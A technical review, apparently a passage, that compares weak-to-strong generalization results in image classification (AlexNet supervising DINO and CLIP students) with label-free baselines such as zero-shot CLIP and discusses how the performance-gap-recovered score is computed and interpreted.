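# Zero-shot CLIP and unsupervised clustering as baselines for weak-to-strong results in image classification

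## How weak-to-strong vision experiments are run and scored

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong pretrained model to become more accurate than the weaker model that supplied its training labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term and a way to measure the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their experiments simulate a future in which people must supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. A small model represents the human supervisor, and a larger model represents the system being supervised. Most of the experiments use language models, but one appendix applies the procedure to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and other groups have since repeated that experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong generalization in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,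 still call it an open research problem.

Image classification is a convenient setting for testing where the student's accuracy comes from, because images can also be classified without weak labels. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, can assign images to classes from the class names alone. Clustering algorithms can sort a pretrained network's outputs into groups. Either method gives a label-free baseline, meaning a classifier built without task labels for individual images, though it may use class names, captions or the number of classes. If such a baseline comes close to the accuracy of a weakly supervised model, the weak labels added little. No study appears to have run weak-to-strong training, zero-shot CLIP and clustering on the same network and images, so comparing all three requires combining figures from separate papers.

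### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The experiment involves three models. The weak supervisor is a less accurate model trained on true labels. The researchers run it on new images whose true labels they withhold, and its predictions are the weak labels. The student is a stronger pretrained model trained on these weak labels, including the wrong ones. The third model is the same strong pretrained model trained on the true labels for the same images, and its accuracy is the strong ceiling. The researchers then test all three on a separate set of labeled images.

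The weak model should label images it was not trained on, because it could otherwise repeat true labels it had memorised and pass them to the student. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) makes this explicit in its formal account of the setup, in which the weak model labels a separate held-out dataset without access to the true labels.

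In the vision version, the student consists of a pretrained network and a linear probe. The network turns each image x into a vector h(x), typically of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The researchers don't change the network's weights, so these vectors are called frozen features. The probe is a classifier with one weight vector w and one offset b per class. It computes a score w·h(x) + b for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weight vectors and offsets, to bring its predicted probabilities close to the labels. Since the scores are linear in the features, the probe can separate two classes only with a flat boundary, and it cannot separate classes that the features mix together.

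The vision experiment freezes the network, so weak labels can only influence where the probe draws its boundaries, and the fixed features limit which boundaries are possible. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues mostly finetuned the whole student, so the weak labels also changed its features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with true labels on the original model averaged 72% accuracy. The average rose to 78% when the team finetuned the model on weak labels before training the probe with true labels. The vision experiment is therefore a cleaner test of what weak labels contribute, although it is also a more restricted form of training.

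### DINO, CLIP and pretraining leakage

DINO is a self-supervised method that trains a network, using only images, to produce matching outputs for different crops and distortions of the same image. Its features tend to place similar objects near one another, but they have no class names attached. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that each image's vector is close to its caption's vector in a shared space. CLIP can therefore compare a new image directly with the name of a class.

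Burns and colleagues chose DINO for their students because of a flaw they saw in their own language experiments, which they call pretraining leakage. Language models are pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, which may include the test tasks in some form. For example, questions very similar to those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions, are highly likely to occur, at least implicitly, in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 series. A strong model pretrained on examples of people doing a task well may need very little supervision to start doing it. Burns and colleagues suspect that superhuman abilities would be harder to draw out of a future model, because its pretraining data would contain no examples of them. Leakage could therefore make their results too optimistic.

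The DINO networks saw no labels for ImageNet or any other classification task during pretraining, and they can't be prompted because they take no text. Burns and colleagues describe such a network's knowledge of the task as latent, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept that weak supervision can draw out latent abilities. A CLIP student would bring the leakage back, because the captions it trains on often name the objects in the images. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* nonetheless extends the setup from language-only models to vision-language models.

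DINO's protection is limited, however, because it was pretrained on images from the task's own dataset. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduces a successor method, lists DINO's pretraining data in its comparison tables as ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class collection that supplies the task. DINO never received the labels, but ImageNet's creators gathered its pictures class by class, so the network learned from images in which each of the 1,000 classes was well represented. Arbitrary photographs would probably have been less useful. Burns and colleagues fairly describe this as "indirect pretraining" on the task.

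### AlexNet as supervisor on ImageNet

The weak supervisor in the appendix is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 trained on the labelled ImageNet training set. Burns and colleagues ran the pretrained network on the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They trained the linear probes on 40,000 of these, about 40 per class, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The students were two DINO networks, a convolutional ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/8, which is a transformer that reads an image as a grid of 8-by-8-pixel patches. They trained the probes using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, for 20 passes over the data with ResNet-50 and 5 with ViT-B/8.

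| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student, trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling, trained on true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Student's gain over AlexNet, in points | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Gap between AlexNet and ceiling, in points | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Performance gap recovered, as published | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their supervisor, even though AlexNet mislabelled more than four in ten test images and presumably did no better on the training images. The ViT-B/8 student, trained on AlexNet's labels, also scored half a point higher than the ResNet-50 probe trained on true labels, a comparison that Burns and colleagues do not draw. That gap is roughly the sampling error on 10,000 test images, so it is safer to treat the two as level. Even so, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 features improved accuracy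 here about as much as correcting all of AlexNet's mistakes.

The last row of the table gives the standard score for such experiments, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student did only as well as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. A PGR of 1, or 100%, means it did as well as it would have if trained on true labels. For ResNet-50, the formula gives (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or 57.7%. The published value is 57.8%, and the difference presumably comes from rounding in the accuracies. For ViT-B/8, the formula gives (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%.

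ViT-B/8 is the more accurate student but has the lower PGR. It gained nearly twice as many points over AlexNet as ResNet-50 did, but its ceiling was so much higher that this gain closed a smaller fraction of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. It would have needed an accuracy of about 67.2% to match ResNet-50's PGR. PGR is therefore unsuitable for choosing the better classifier.

### How far the score moves between runs

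A narrow gap also makes PGR unstable. The gap between AlexNet and the ResNet-50 ceiling is only 7.1 points, so one extra point of student accuracy adds 14 points of PGR, compared with 5 to 6 points for ViT-B/8. Burns and colleagues published a single value for each student, without error margins.

The PGR can change considerably when the experiment is repeated. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with the same ready-made AlexNet over five random splits of the validation set. AlexNet averaged 56.3% and the ceiling 64.0%, close to the original figures, but the PGR averaged 74.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 57.8% in the original. The new PGR corresponds to a student accuracy of about 62%, little more than a point above the original. The original PGR is nearly three standard deviations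 below the new average, so the choice of split is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Jeon and colleagues searched over learning rates and training lengths for each experiment, which may account for the rest.

Their ViT-B/8 result differed even more from that of Burns and colleagues. In ten runs, the student reached 66.8%, with a supervisor at 54.9% and a ceiling of 74.5%. This gives a PGR of 61.0%, compared with 41.5% for Burns and colleagues. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Jeon and colleagues replaced and retrained AlexNet's final layer to obtain several distinct supervisors. Even so, their student was clearly better, although its supervisor was slightly worse and its ceiling almost the same. In both papers, the ViT-B/8 student has the lower PGR of the two students.

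Changing only the way the probe learns has a similar effect. Mulgund and Pabbaraju gave the student a weighted mixture of 100 linear classifiers instead of one and reversed the direction in which the training objective compares the student's predictions with the weak labels. Their ViT-B/8 student also beat the original 64.2%, and they report that only the probe's training differed from the original setup. Jeon and colleagues compared several training methods on ImageNet, all with a single AlexNet supervisor and the same DINO features, and found differences in PGR of almost 13 points. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised PGR from 61.0% to 68.1%, while passing the labels through an intermediate DINO ResNet-50 lowered it to 55.4%.

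A probe trained on 40 images per class does not capture everything the features offer, so the strong ceiling falls short of Burns and colleagues' intuitive description of it as "everything the strong model knows". *DINOv2* reports that a linear probe on DINO features from ViT-S/8, a smaller network than ViT-B/8, reaches 79.2% on ImageNet. That figure cannot simply replace the 74.9%, because it comes from a different paper and follows the usual practice of training on the full labelled training set of well over a million images. It suggests, however, that the shortage of labels held the ceiling down. With a ceiling of 79.2%, the same ViT-B/8 student would have a PGR of about 34%.

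The same evaluation includes a simpler classifier, k-nearest neighbours, which predicts an image's class by a vote among the most similar labelled images. It reaches 78.6%, within a point of the probe, without fitting any boundaries. It uses true labels, so it is not a label-free baseline, but its accuracy shows that images of the same class already lie close together in DINO's features before any classifier is trained on them.

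### Outcome and contribution

Burns and colleagues argue that the weak supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows", not teach it anything new. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, AlexNet's labels specify which task the probe should learn, and DINO's features already support that task. Burns and colleagues also worry that a student trained to imitate a supervisor may learn the supervisor's errors along with the task.

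Burns and colleagues note that high PGRs in their language experiments might arise simply because strong models can solve many of the tasks from a plain prompt, without a supervisor. On seven representative tasks, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest, where a prompt containing five correctly labelled examples became competitive with finetuning on many tasks. The models had also seen chess games in pretraining, and finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some of them solve fewer chess puzzles than they had with no finetuning. PGR does not measure this loss, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the strong model before finetuning.

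The ImageNet experiment has no such comparison. The published table gives results for AlexNet, the two students and the two ceilings, but not for DINO features used without any labels. DINO cannot be prompted, which was part of the reason for choosing it, but its features could have been clustered.

PGR measures how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling the student closed. In that sense, the 41.5% for ViT-B/8 is correct, subject to the instability described above, and it is useful for comparing training methods on the same pair of models. It does not measure how much the supervision contributed, so the 41.5% cannot be read as the share of the strong model's ability that AlexNet's labels drew out. The numerator includes all of the student's accuracy above the weak supervisor's, whether it came from the labels or was already available in the features.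 If a label-free classifier on the same ViT-B/8 features also reached 64.2%, the PGR would still be 41.5%, even though that accuracy could be reached without AlexNet.

There is evidence that features alone do not determine the student's accuracy either. Jeon and colleagues also ran the ResNet-50 experiment on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificially degraded images. On images with altered contrast, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 9.2%. The strong ceiling was still 52.0%, so the features retained most of what a classifier needs, but the PGR was only 2.7%, which puts the student at roughly 10%. On 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than its supervisor. Labels this poor evidently failed to teach the probe distinctions that were present in the features. PGR would be the same whether or not a label-free method could have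 found them.

To judge how much weak labels contribute, we need to know how accurate a classifier built on strong pretrained features can be without them. That depends on what other information the method may use. With no information about the classes, it can only guess, which gives 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP needs the class names and a text encoder trained on captions. Clustering DINO features needs neither, but it produces unnamed groups that someone must then match to classes. If either method exceeds AlexNet's 56.6%, PGR currently counts the excess as a gain from the weak labels, and a fairer score would measure gains from the higher accuracy instead.

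## Classifying with CLIP from class names alone

Given only the class names, all nine versions of the original CLIP model classify ImageNet's photographs more accurately than AlexNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP at OpenAI and called this use of it zero-shot transfer. "Zero-shot" here means that CLIP did not train on the dataset it is classifying, but its training pictures surely included many herons, school buses and other members of ImageNet's classes.

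### Learning from captions

CLIP's image and text encoders output vectors of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. Let v_i be the vector of image i and u_j the vector of caption j. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, by minimising this loss:

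L(image to text) = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(v_i·u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i·u_j / τ) ]

The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. A second loss uses the probability of the correct image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it at or above 0.01.

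Radford et al. trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. They point out that each training step therefore resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes, each defined by a piece of text and illustrated by one image. Zero-shot classification repeats this task with class names instead of captions.

### Turning class names into a classifier

The user first writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a heron". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector u_c, and the image encoder turns the new photograph into a vector v. The probability of class c is then

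P(c) = exp(v·u_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(v·u_k / τ)

and the prediction is the class with the highest probability. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey of how researchers adapt such models to new tasks, give the same formula for models with separate image and text encoders.

Suppose the shared space has only three dimensions, τ is 0.1, and a photograph of a crane (the bird) has the vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

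| Class name in the prompt | Text vector | Similarity to the photograph | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heron | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.960 | 70% |
| crane | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.872 | 29% |
| school bus | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.480 | 1% |

The prediction is "heron", which is wrong. Lowering the temperature τ to 0.01 would raise the probability of "heron" above 99.9% without changing the prediction, since temperature affects the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

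The error comes from the third coordinate, which in this example is high for machinery. "Crane" is also the name of a construction machine, so its text vector lies partly in that direction. Radford and colleagues ran into this problem because ImageNet has one class for the bird and another for the machine. They dealt with poor prompts by writing several per class and averaging the text vectors. Suppose a second prompt for the bird has the vector (0.48, 0.80, −0.36). Its similarity to the photograph is 0.928, which is still lower than the similarity for "heron". But the average of the two crane vectors, rescaled to length 1, is about (0.60, 0.80, 0.07), and its similarity is 0.998, which is high enough to correct the prediction. The two prompts had errors in opposite directions on the third coordinate, so averaging removed most of the error.

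This procedure is a linear classifier. CLIP's score for a class, v·u_c / τ, has the same form as a linear probe's score, w·h(x) + b. The weights are the text vectors u_c in the table, divided by τ, and there is no offset. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates these weights from a description of the classes. A probe can also vary the length of its weight vectors and add offsets, but otherwise the two methods differ only in where the weights come from.

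Radford and colleagues trained their own probes of CLIP's transformer versions on the features from just before the last linear step into the shared space. The zero-shot classifier is still linear in these features, because a linear step followed by a dot product is itself a dot product with the earlier features. Rescaling an image's vector to length 1 multiplies all its class scores by the same factor, so the winning class stays the same. The probe could therefore have learned any classifier that the text encoder can produce. If a probe is much more accurate than the zero-shot classifier, the features can separate the classes better than a classifier built from the class names alone does.

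### ImageNet accuracy beside the AlexNet-to-DINO students

The table below compares the ImageNet accuracy that Radford and colleagues report for CLIP with the accuracy that Burns and colleagues report for the DINO students they trained on AlexNet's labels.

| Image network | CLIP, from class names | CLIP, linear probe on true labels | DINO student, on AlexNet's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 73.3% | 60.7% |
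| ViT-B/16 (CLIP) or ViT-B/8 (DINO) | 68.6% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| ViT-L/14, with larger input images | 76.2% | 85.4% | none |

CLIP's ResNet-50 is 3 points more accurate than AlexNet (56.6%) but about a point less accurate than the ResNet-50 student. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is 12 points above AlexNet and more than 4 above the ViT-B/8 student. With the smaller network, class names alone therefore work about as well as AlexNet's labels, and with the larger one they work better.

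CLIP's lead over the ViT-B/8 student depends on how that student was trained. Jeon and colleagues' version reached 66.8%, which reduces the lead to about 2 points. When they added a confidence term to the training, the PGR they report corresponds to a student accuracy of roughly 68%, level with CLIP's ViT-B/16. Their ResNet-50 student reached about 62%, which puts CLIP a little further behind.

The networks also differ. CLIP's ViT-B/16 reads patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so DINO's ViT-B/8 processes four times as many patches for the same image. This should favour the DINO student, yet it scored lower. CLIP's ResNet-50 is a modified design that ends with an attention layer instead of the usual averaging. Radford and colleagues also tested on all 50,000 validation images, not just 10,000. The smaller set has a sampling error of about half a point, which matters for the ResNet-50 comparison but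 not much for the ViT comparison.

The largest mismatch by far is in the pretraining data. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as DINO, and its images had captions. Radford and colleagues also trained a CLIP ResNet-50 on only the roughly 15 million YFCC100M images that had usable English text. On ImageNet, this network reached 31.3% zero-shot accuracy, far below AlexNet's accuracy, and 62.0% with a linear probe. These results are 28 and 11 points lower, respectively, than those of the full CLIP ResNet-50. Training on less data made the features somewhat worse, but it weakened the link between features and class names much more. CLIP is therefore a strong baseline only because it trained on so many captioned images.

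These figures date from 2021, and later models of the same kind are better. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on recognising human actions in the Kinetics-400 video dataset without training on it. With a ViT-B image encoder, CLIP scored 49.5%, SigLIP 2 57.8% and Perception Encoder 65.4%. Both newer models had processed at least three times as many training samples as CLIP. These results suggest that 68.6% is a low estimate of the ImageNet accuracy that class names can now achieve with a network of this size, although video results don't translate directly to ImageNet.

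### How far the baseline is label-free

Zero-shot CLIP counts as a label-free baseline, but it depends on a great deal of human input, starting with the captions it was trained on. A caption that names the object in a photograph gives the model much the same information as a label. Radford and colleagues call their approach "natural language supervision" and note that other researchers have described similar methods as anything from unsupervised to supervised.

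Class names add information of their own. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model was as accurate zero-shot as a linear classifier trained on the same features with 16 labelled images per class, so the 1,000 names were worth about 16,000 correct labels. The DINO students had 40 AlexNet labels per class, of which about 23 were correct if AlexNet was as accurate on those images as on the test images. The class names and AlexNet's labels therefore provide roughly similar amounts of information, although CLIP's features differ from DINO's and wrong labels can do harm as well as dilute the correct ones.

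A class name also helps only if the text encoder has learned what it refers to. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. They averaged 54% accuracy without examples and 76% with one example of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% from the breed names alone, presumably because its training data often paired those names with pictures.

#### Prompts and development on ImageNet

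Putting the class name into the prompt "A photo of a {label}." improved CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over using the bare name, and averaging over 80 prompts added another 3.5 points. If ViT-B/16 gained the same 4.8 points in total, its accuracy with bare class names would be about 64%, no better than the original ViT-B/8 student's. Its lead over that student may therefore come entirely from the prompts.

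Finding out whether a prompt helps requires labelled test images, even though writing one doesn't. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing CLIP, and that this is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. They also used zero-shot ImageNet accuracy to choose the training method. They first tried training a model to write captions, then to predict which words a caption contained, and finally to match whole captions with images, and they chose matching because accuracy rose fastest with it.

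DINO may have benefited from ImageNet labels in a similar way. *DINOv2* notes that most self-supervised methods used ImageNet validation accuracy as a debugging signal during development. A DINO student's features are therefore not completely independent of ImageNet's labels, though this does not make the two baselines equal.

#### How often the classes appear in the captions

Radford and colleagues built CLIP's dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added any missing entries from WordNet, a database of word meanings. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the queries included the names of the test classes, along with several hundred thousand other concepts.

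An experiment with two training sets gives some idea of how much this matters. Radford and colleagues trained one CLIP ResNet-50 on the YFCC100M photographs and another on an equally large sample of their own dataset. Averaged over all their tests, zero-shot accuracy was almost identical, at 29.6% and 30.0%. On particular subjects it differed widely:

| Dataset | Zero-shot, YFCC100M | Zero-shot, CLIP's data | Linear probe, YFCC100M | Linear probe, CLIP's data |
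|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 48.6% | 21.7% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 19.9% | 4.5% | 47.4% | 35.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 3.8% | 10.9% | 31.4% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet | 31.3% | 27.6% | 62.0% | 60.8% |

Radford and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much relevant material each set contains. Amateur photographers often take pictures of birds and flowers, while cars seem to be common in CLIP's data. They did not count how often each class appeared, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Both networks separate the flower species well when a probe has labels, but one is more than twice as accurate as the other when classifying from names alone. How often a name appears with a suitable picture therefore probably affects zero-shot accuracy, even where the features are good.

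#### Near-duplicates of the test images

CLIP's training data might also contain some of the test images. To check, Radford and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise copies of an image after cropping, resizing, compression and similar changes. They used it to split each of 35 test datasets into images with a near-duplicate in the training data and images without one. They then measured how much higher a large CLIP model's accuracy was on the whole dataset than on the images without near-duplicates.

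The overlap had little effect on accuracy. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine datasets had no detected overlap. Accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images had near-duplicates. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap at 21.5% but gained only 0.2 points. Its duplicates often came with captions that did not mention the location, so having seen those images in training would not have helped.

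Radford and colleagues could not check how many duplicates the detector missed among 400 million images. The duplicates may also differ in difficulty from the clean images. On the video dataset Kinetics-700, for example, many of the supposed duplicates were just black frames. But these errors would have to be very large for duplicates to explain CLIP's 12-point lead over AlexNet.

Training images can resemble test images without being copies of them, and this resemblance seems to matter more than duplication. CLIP's best model classifies the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset with 88% accuracy, below the 92.5% of a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data. They conclude that CLIP does little to improve generalisation to unfamiliar data, and relies instead on a training set so varied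 that most data will be familiar. By this reasoning, DINO has a greater advantage than CLIP on ImageNet, because it trained on ImageNet images.

### What CLIP's accuracy says about DINO's features

CLIP's results show that ImageNet classification is easy to elicit from at least one kind of pretrained model. AlexNet's labels therefore seem unnecessary for someone who only needs an ImageNet classifier and can choose the model. But the results reveal very little about DINO, because CLIP would score 68.6% however good or bad DINO's features were. Whether AlexNet's labels added anything to DINO depends on how DINO's own features group the images.

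CLIP's advantage may come entirely from its text encoder. Radford and colleagues also trained linear probes, using all of ImageNet's labelled training images, on networks pretrained without captions. A ResNet-50 from the self-supervised method BYOL reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as CLIP's ResNet-50, and one from SimCLRv2 reached 73.8%. These networks separate ImageNet's classes as well as CLIP's does, but they have no text encoder to supply a classifier's weights. The same may be true of DINO.

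Devillers, Choksi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (2021) by comparing ResNet-50 networks trained with and without language. They tested the networks' features on six image datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and bird species, using few-shot learning, clustering and linear probes. CLIP's features were no better than those of the vision-only networks in any of the three settings, although CLIP had trained on far more images. But the vision-only networks had all learned from labelled images, so the result does not apply directly to DINO.

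Devillers and colleagues also compared how far apart each network places every pair of ImageNet classes. The vision-only networks closely resembled one another, while CLIP and the other networks trained with language differed from them. Two classes that CLIP separates easily may therefore be close together in a vision-only network, or vice versa. This is another reason not to treat CLIP's accuracy as an estimate of what DINO's features contain.

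A more relevant test would freeze an image-only network and train a connection between it and text. Chen and colleagues did something close to this with V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised network for images and video. They kept its weights fixed and used captioned images to train a second network, which predicts each caption's vector from V-JEPA 2's output. After about 2 billion training samples, the combined system classified ImageNet images from class names with 61.6% accuracy, without averaging over prompts, which is 5 percentage points higher than AlexNet. V-JEPA 2's output must therefore contain many of the distinctions ImageNet requires, even though V-JEPA 2 itself was never trained on captions.

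The test still differs from a zero-shot classifier on DINO features. The second network had 490 million adjustable parameters, more than V-JEPA 2, and could transform the features in complicated ways that a linear probe cannot. Its captions also supplied a lot of human information. The result shows that language can help turn frozen image-only features into an ImageNet classifier, but not that the classes are already easy to separate without language.

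### Where class names are not enough

ImageNet consists mostly of everyday objects and animals, which suits CLIP. CLIP does much worse on more specialised datasets. The table gives Radford and colleagues' figures for the ViT-B/16 model.

| Dataset | Classes | From class names | Linear probe on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 cat and dog breeds | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 objects and animals | 68.6% | 80.2% |
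| FGVC Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 27.1% | 59.5% |
| EuroSAT | 10 types of land in satellite images | 54.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 56.0% | 99.0% |
| PatchCamelyon | tumour or no tumour in tissue images | 48.1% | 83.5% |

Zero-shot accuracy can be low because the features separate the classes poorly or because the class names are a poor guide to them. A linear probe helps tell these causes apart. On FGVC Aircraft, even the probe reaches only 59.5%, so the features separate the variants poorly. Classifying from the names lowers accuracy further, to 27.1%. Radford and colleagues suspect that results on such fine-grained tasks depend mainly on how much relevant material the pretraining data contained.

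On EuroSAT, a probe on CLIP's features separates the ten types of land almost perfectly, so the 43-point gap comes from the text vectors. They point in the wrong directions, even though Radford and colleagues adapted the prompt to "a satellite photo of a {label}." This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that basic prompts give poor results on specialised tasks because they contain little more than the class name, while captions in the pretraining data usually describe an image in some detail. One common remedy is to learn the prompt from a few labelled images, but the result is no longer a label-free baseline.

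Larger models do not reliably solve this problem. Among CLIP's five ResNets, zero-shot accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 41.1% for the smallest to 33.1% for the next smallest, and only the largest, at 59.4%, clearly beat the smallest. Probe accuracy rose steadily over the same five models, from 95.2% to 97.1%, so the features improved even where zero-shot accuracy fell.

Labels can provide information that class names lack, and very few may be enough. Radford and colleagues estimated that a linear classifier needs a median of 5.4 labelled images per class, across their datasets, to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. On EuroSAT and Flowers102, one image per class was enough to exceed it. On datasets like these, even labels from an error-prone supervisor could raise accuracy well above what CLIP achieves from class names alone.

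## Weak-to-strong students compared with zero-shot accuracy on the same data

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* introduces class prototype learning, which trains a zero-shot CLIP classifier on weak labels. Before training, the student is zero-shot CLIP with one prompt per class, so its improvement during training would measure what the weak labels add to the class names. However, the paper reports only the accuracy after training, so this contribution has to be judged from indirect evidence.

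### From class names to trained prototypes

A prototype is a vector that represents a class. At the start, each class's prototype is CLIP's text vector for the prompt "a photo of a {label}". As in zero-shot CLIP, the student turns cosine similarities into probabilities p_s(c) using a temperature τ. The weak supervisor is an ordinary image classifier without a text encoder, and its outputs become probabilities p_w(c) in the same way. For each image, training minimises

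L = Σ_c p_w(c) log [ p_w(c) / p_s(c) ]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's probability for each class matches the supervisor's. Training changes the prototypes but not CLIP's two encoders.

The derivative of L with respect to the student's similarity for class c is (p_s(c) − p_w(c)) / τ. Suppose the supervisor gives an image a 70% chance of showing a teapot and the student gives it 50%. Training then turns the teapot prototype towards the image's vector, and turns away the prototype of any class that the student rated higher than the supervisor did. The loss doesn't keep the prototypes near the class names, so with enough training the student would copy the supervisor, including its mistakes, as closely as the features allow.

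It is unclear how far the prototypes moved. On the smallest dataset, the researchers trained for 10 passes over roughly 9,300 images in batches of 512, or about 190 steps. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01, which can change each coordinate of a prototype by about 0.01 per step. A CLIP vector has length 1 and several hundred coordinates, most of them smaller than 0.1, so 190 steps could move a prototype far from its class name. But the researchers kept the version that did best on validation images, which may have been an early one.

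### Results on six kinds of picture

The main experiments use DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of common objects in six styles, or domains. The researchers treated each domain as a separate task. They trained the supervisor on the domain's training set with true labels, then used it to label 80% of the test set. They trained the student on about four fifths of those images and used the rest for tuning. They kept the other 20% of the test set for the final evaluation.

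The table gives the published accuracies, averaged over five runs, and the PGR calculated from them. The linear probe in the third column uses the same kind of CLIP features and also learns to match the supervisor's probabilities, but does not use the text encoder.

| Domain | Weak supervisor | Student: linear probe | Student: prototypes | Strong ceiling | PGR of prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
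| Clipart | 67.15% | 70.69% | 73.10% | 74.27% | 84% |
| Infograph | 31.71% | 35.78% | 46.14% | 50.84% | 75% |
| Painting | 67.90% | 68.28% | 71.80% | 72.24% | 90% |
| Quickdraw | 46.70% | 48.15% | 47.96% | 49.92% | 39% |
| Real | 85.10% | 83.66% | 85.41% | 85.34% | 129% |
| Sketch | 52.26% | 59.88% | 64.01% | 66.64% | 82% |

The prototype students beat their supervisors in every domain, and five of the six PGRs are 75% or higher, well above the 41.5% that Burns and colleagues found for DINO ViT-B/8. The PGR of 129% on Real (photographs) means very little, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 0.24 points.

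The gaps are narrow partly because the supervisors, called "weak" because they are smaller, had more training data than the students. On Clipart, the supervisor trained on 33,525 images with true labels, about 97 per class. The strong model had at most 34 per class, even when it was trained on true labels to measure its ceiling. The supervisors were also probably pretrained, since they reached 85% on Real after only three passes over the training data.

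The description of the test set is ambiguous. The researchers set aside 20% of it for evaluation but describe the final scores as coming from the whole test set. This seems more likely to be a slip in notation than a literal description, because a footnote restricts the test set to the testing phase. If it were literal, most of the test images would also have been used to train the student, and the ceiling model would have trained on their true labels. The ceiling would then be too high and the PGRs probably too low.

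#### What the class names may have added

No table gives the accuracy of the prototypes before training. A zero-shot figure from another paper would be a poor substitute, because the researchers don't say which version of CLIP they used for their main results. The versions that Radford and colleagues tested differ by almost 17 points in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The missing number matters because the Clipart student's PGR would be 84% whether it started at 72% and gained about 1 point from the weak labels or started at 60% and gained 13.

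Comparing the prototypes with the linear probe gives a rough indication of how much the class names added. Both learned from the same supervisor, but the prototypes beat the probe by 10.4 points on Infograph, 4.1 on Sketch, 3.5 on Painting, 2.4 on Clipart and 1.8 on Real. The text vectors are the most obvious reason for this lead, but they may not be the only one, because the probe's offsets and adjustable vector lengths also give it more ways to fit the supervisor's errors.

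A second linear probe, trained with cross-entropy on a single label per image, did worse than its supervisor in five of the six domains. On Painting it scored 64.9%, 3 points below the supervisor. Whether a student beats its supervisor therefore depends heavily on how it learns from the labels, not just on the quality of CLIP's features.

### Five supervisors for one student

If the prototype student's accuracy came mainly from the weak labels, better labels should make it more accurate. The researchers tested this on Clipart with five supervisors. The table also includes prompt tuning, which keeps the class names and learns the vectors around them in the prompt.

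| Supervisor | Its accuracy | Linear probe, one label per image | Linear probe, probabilities | Prompt tuning, probabilities | Prototypes |
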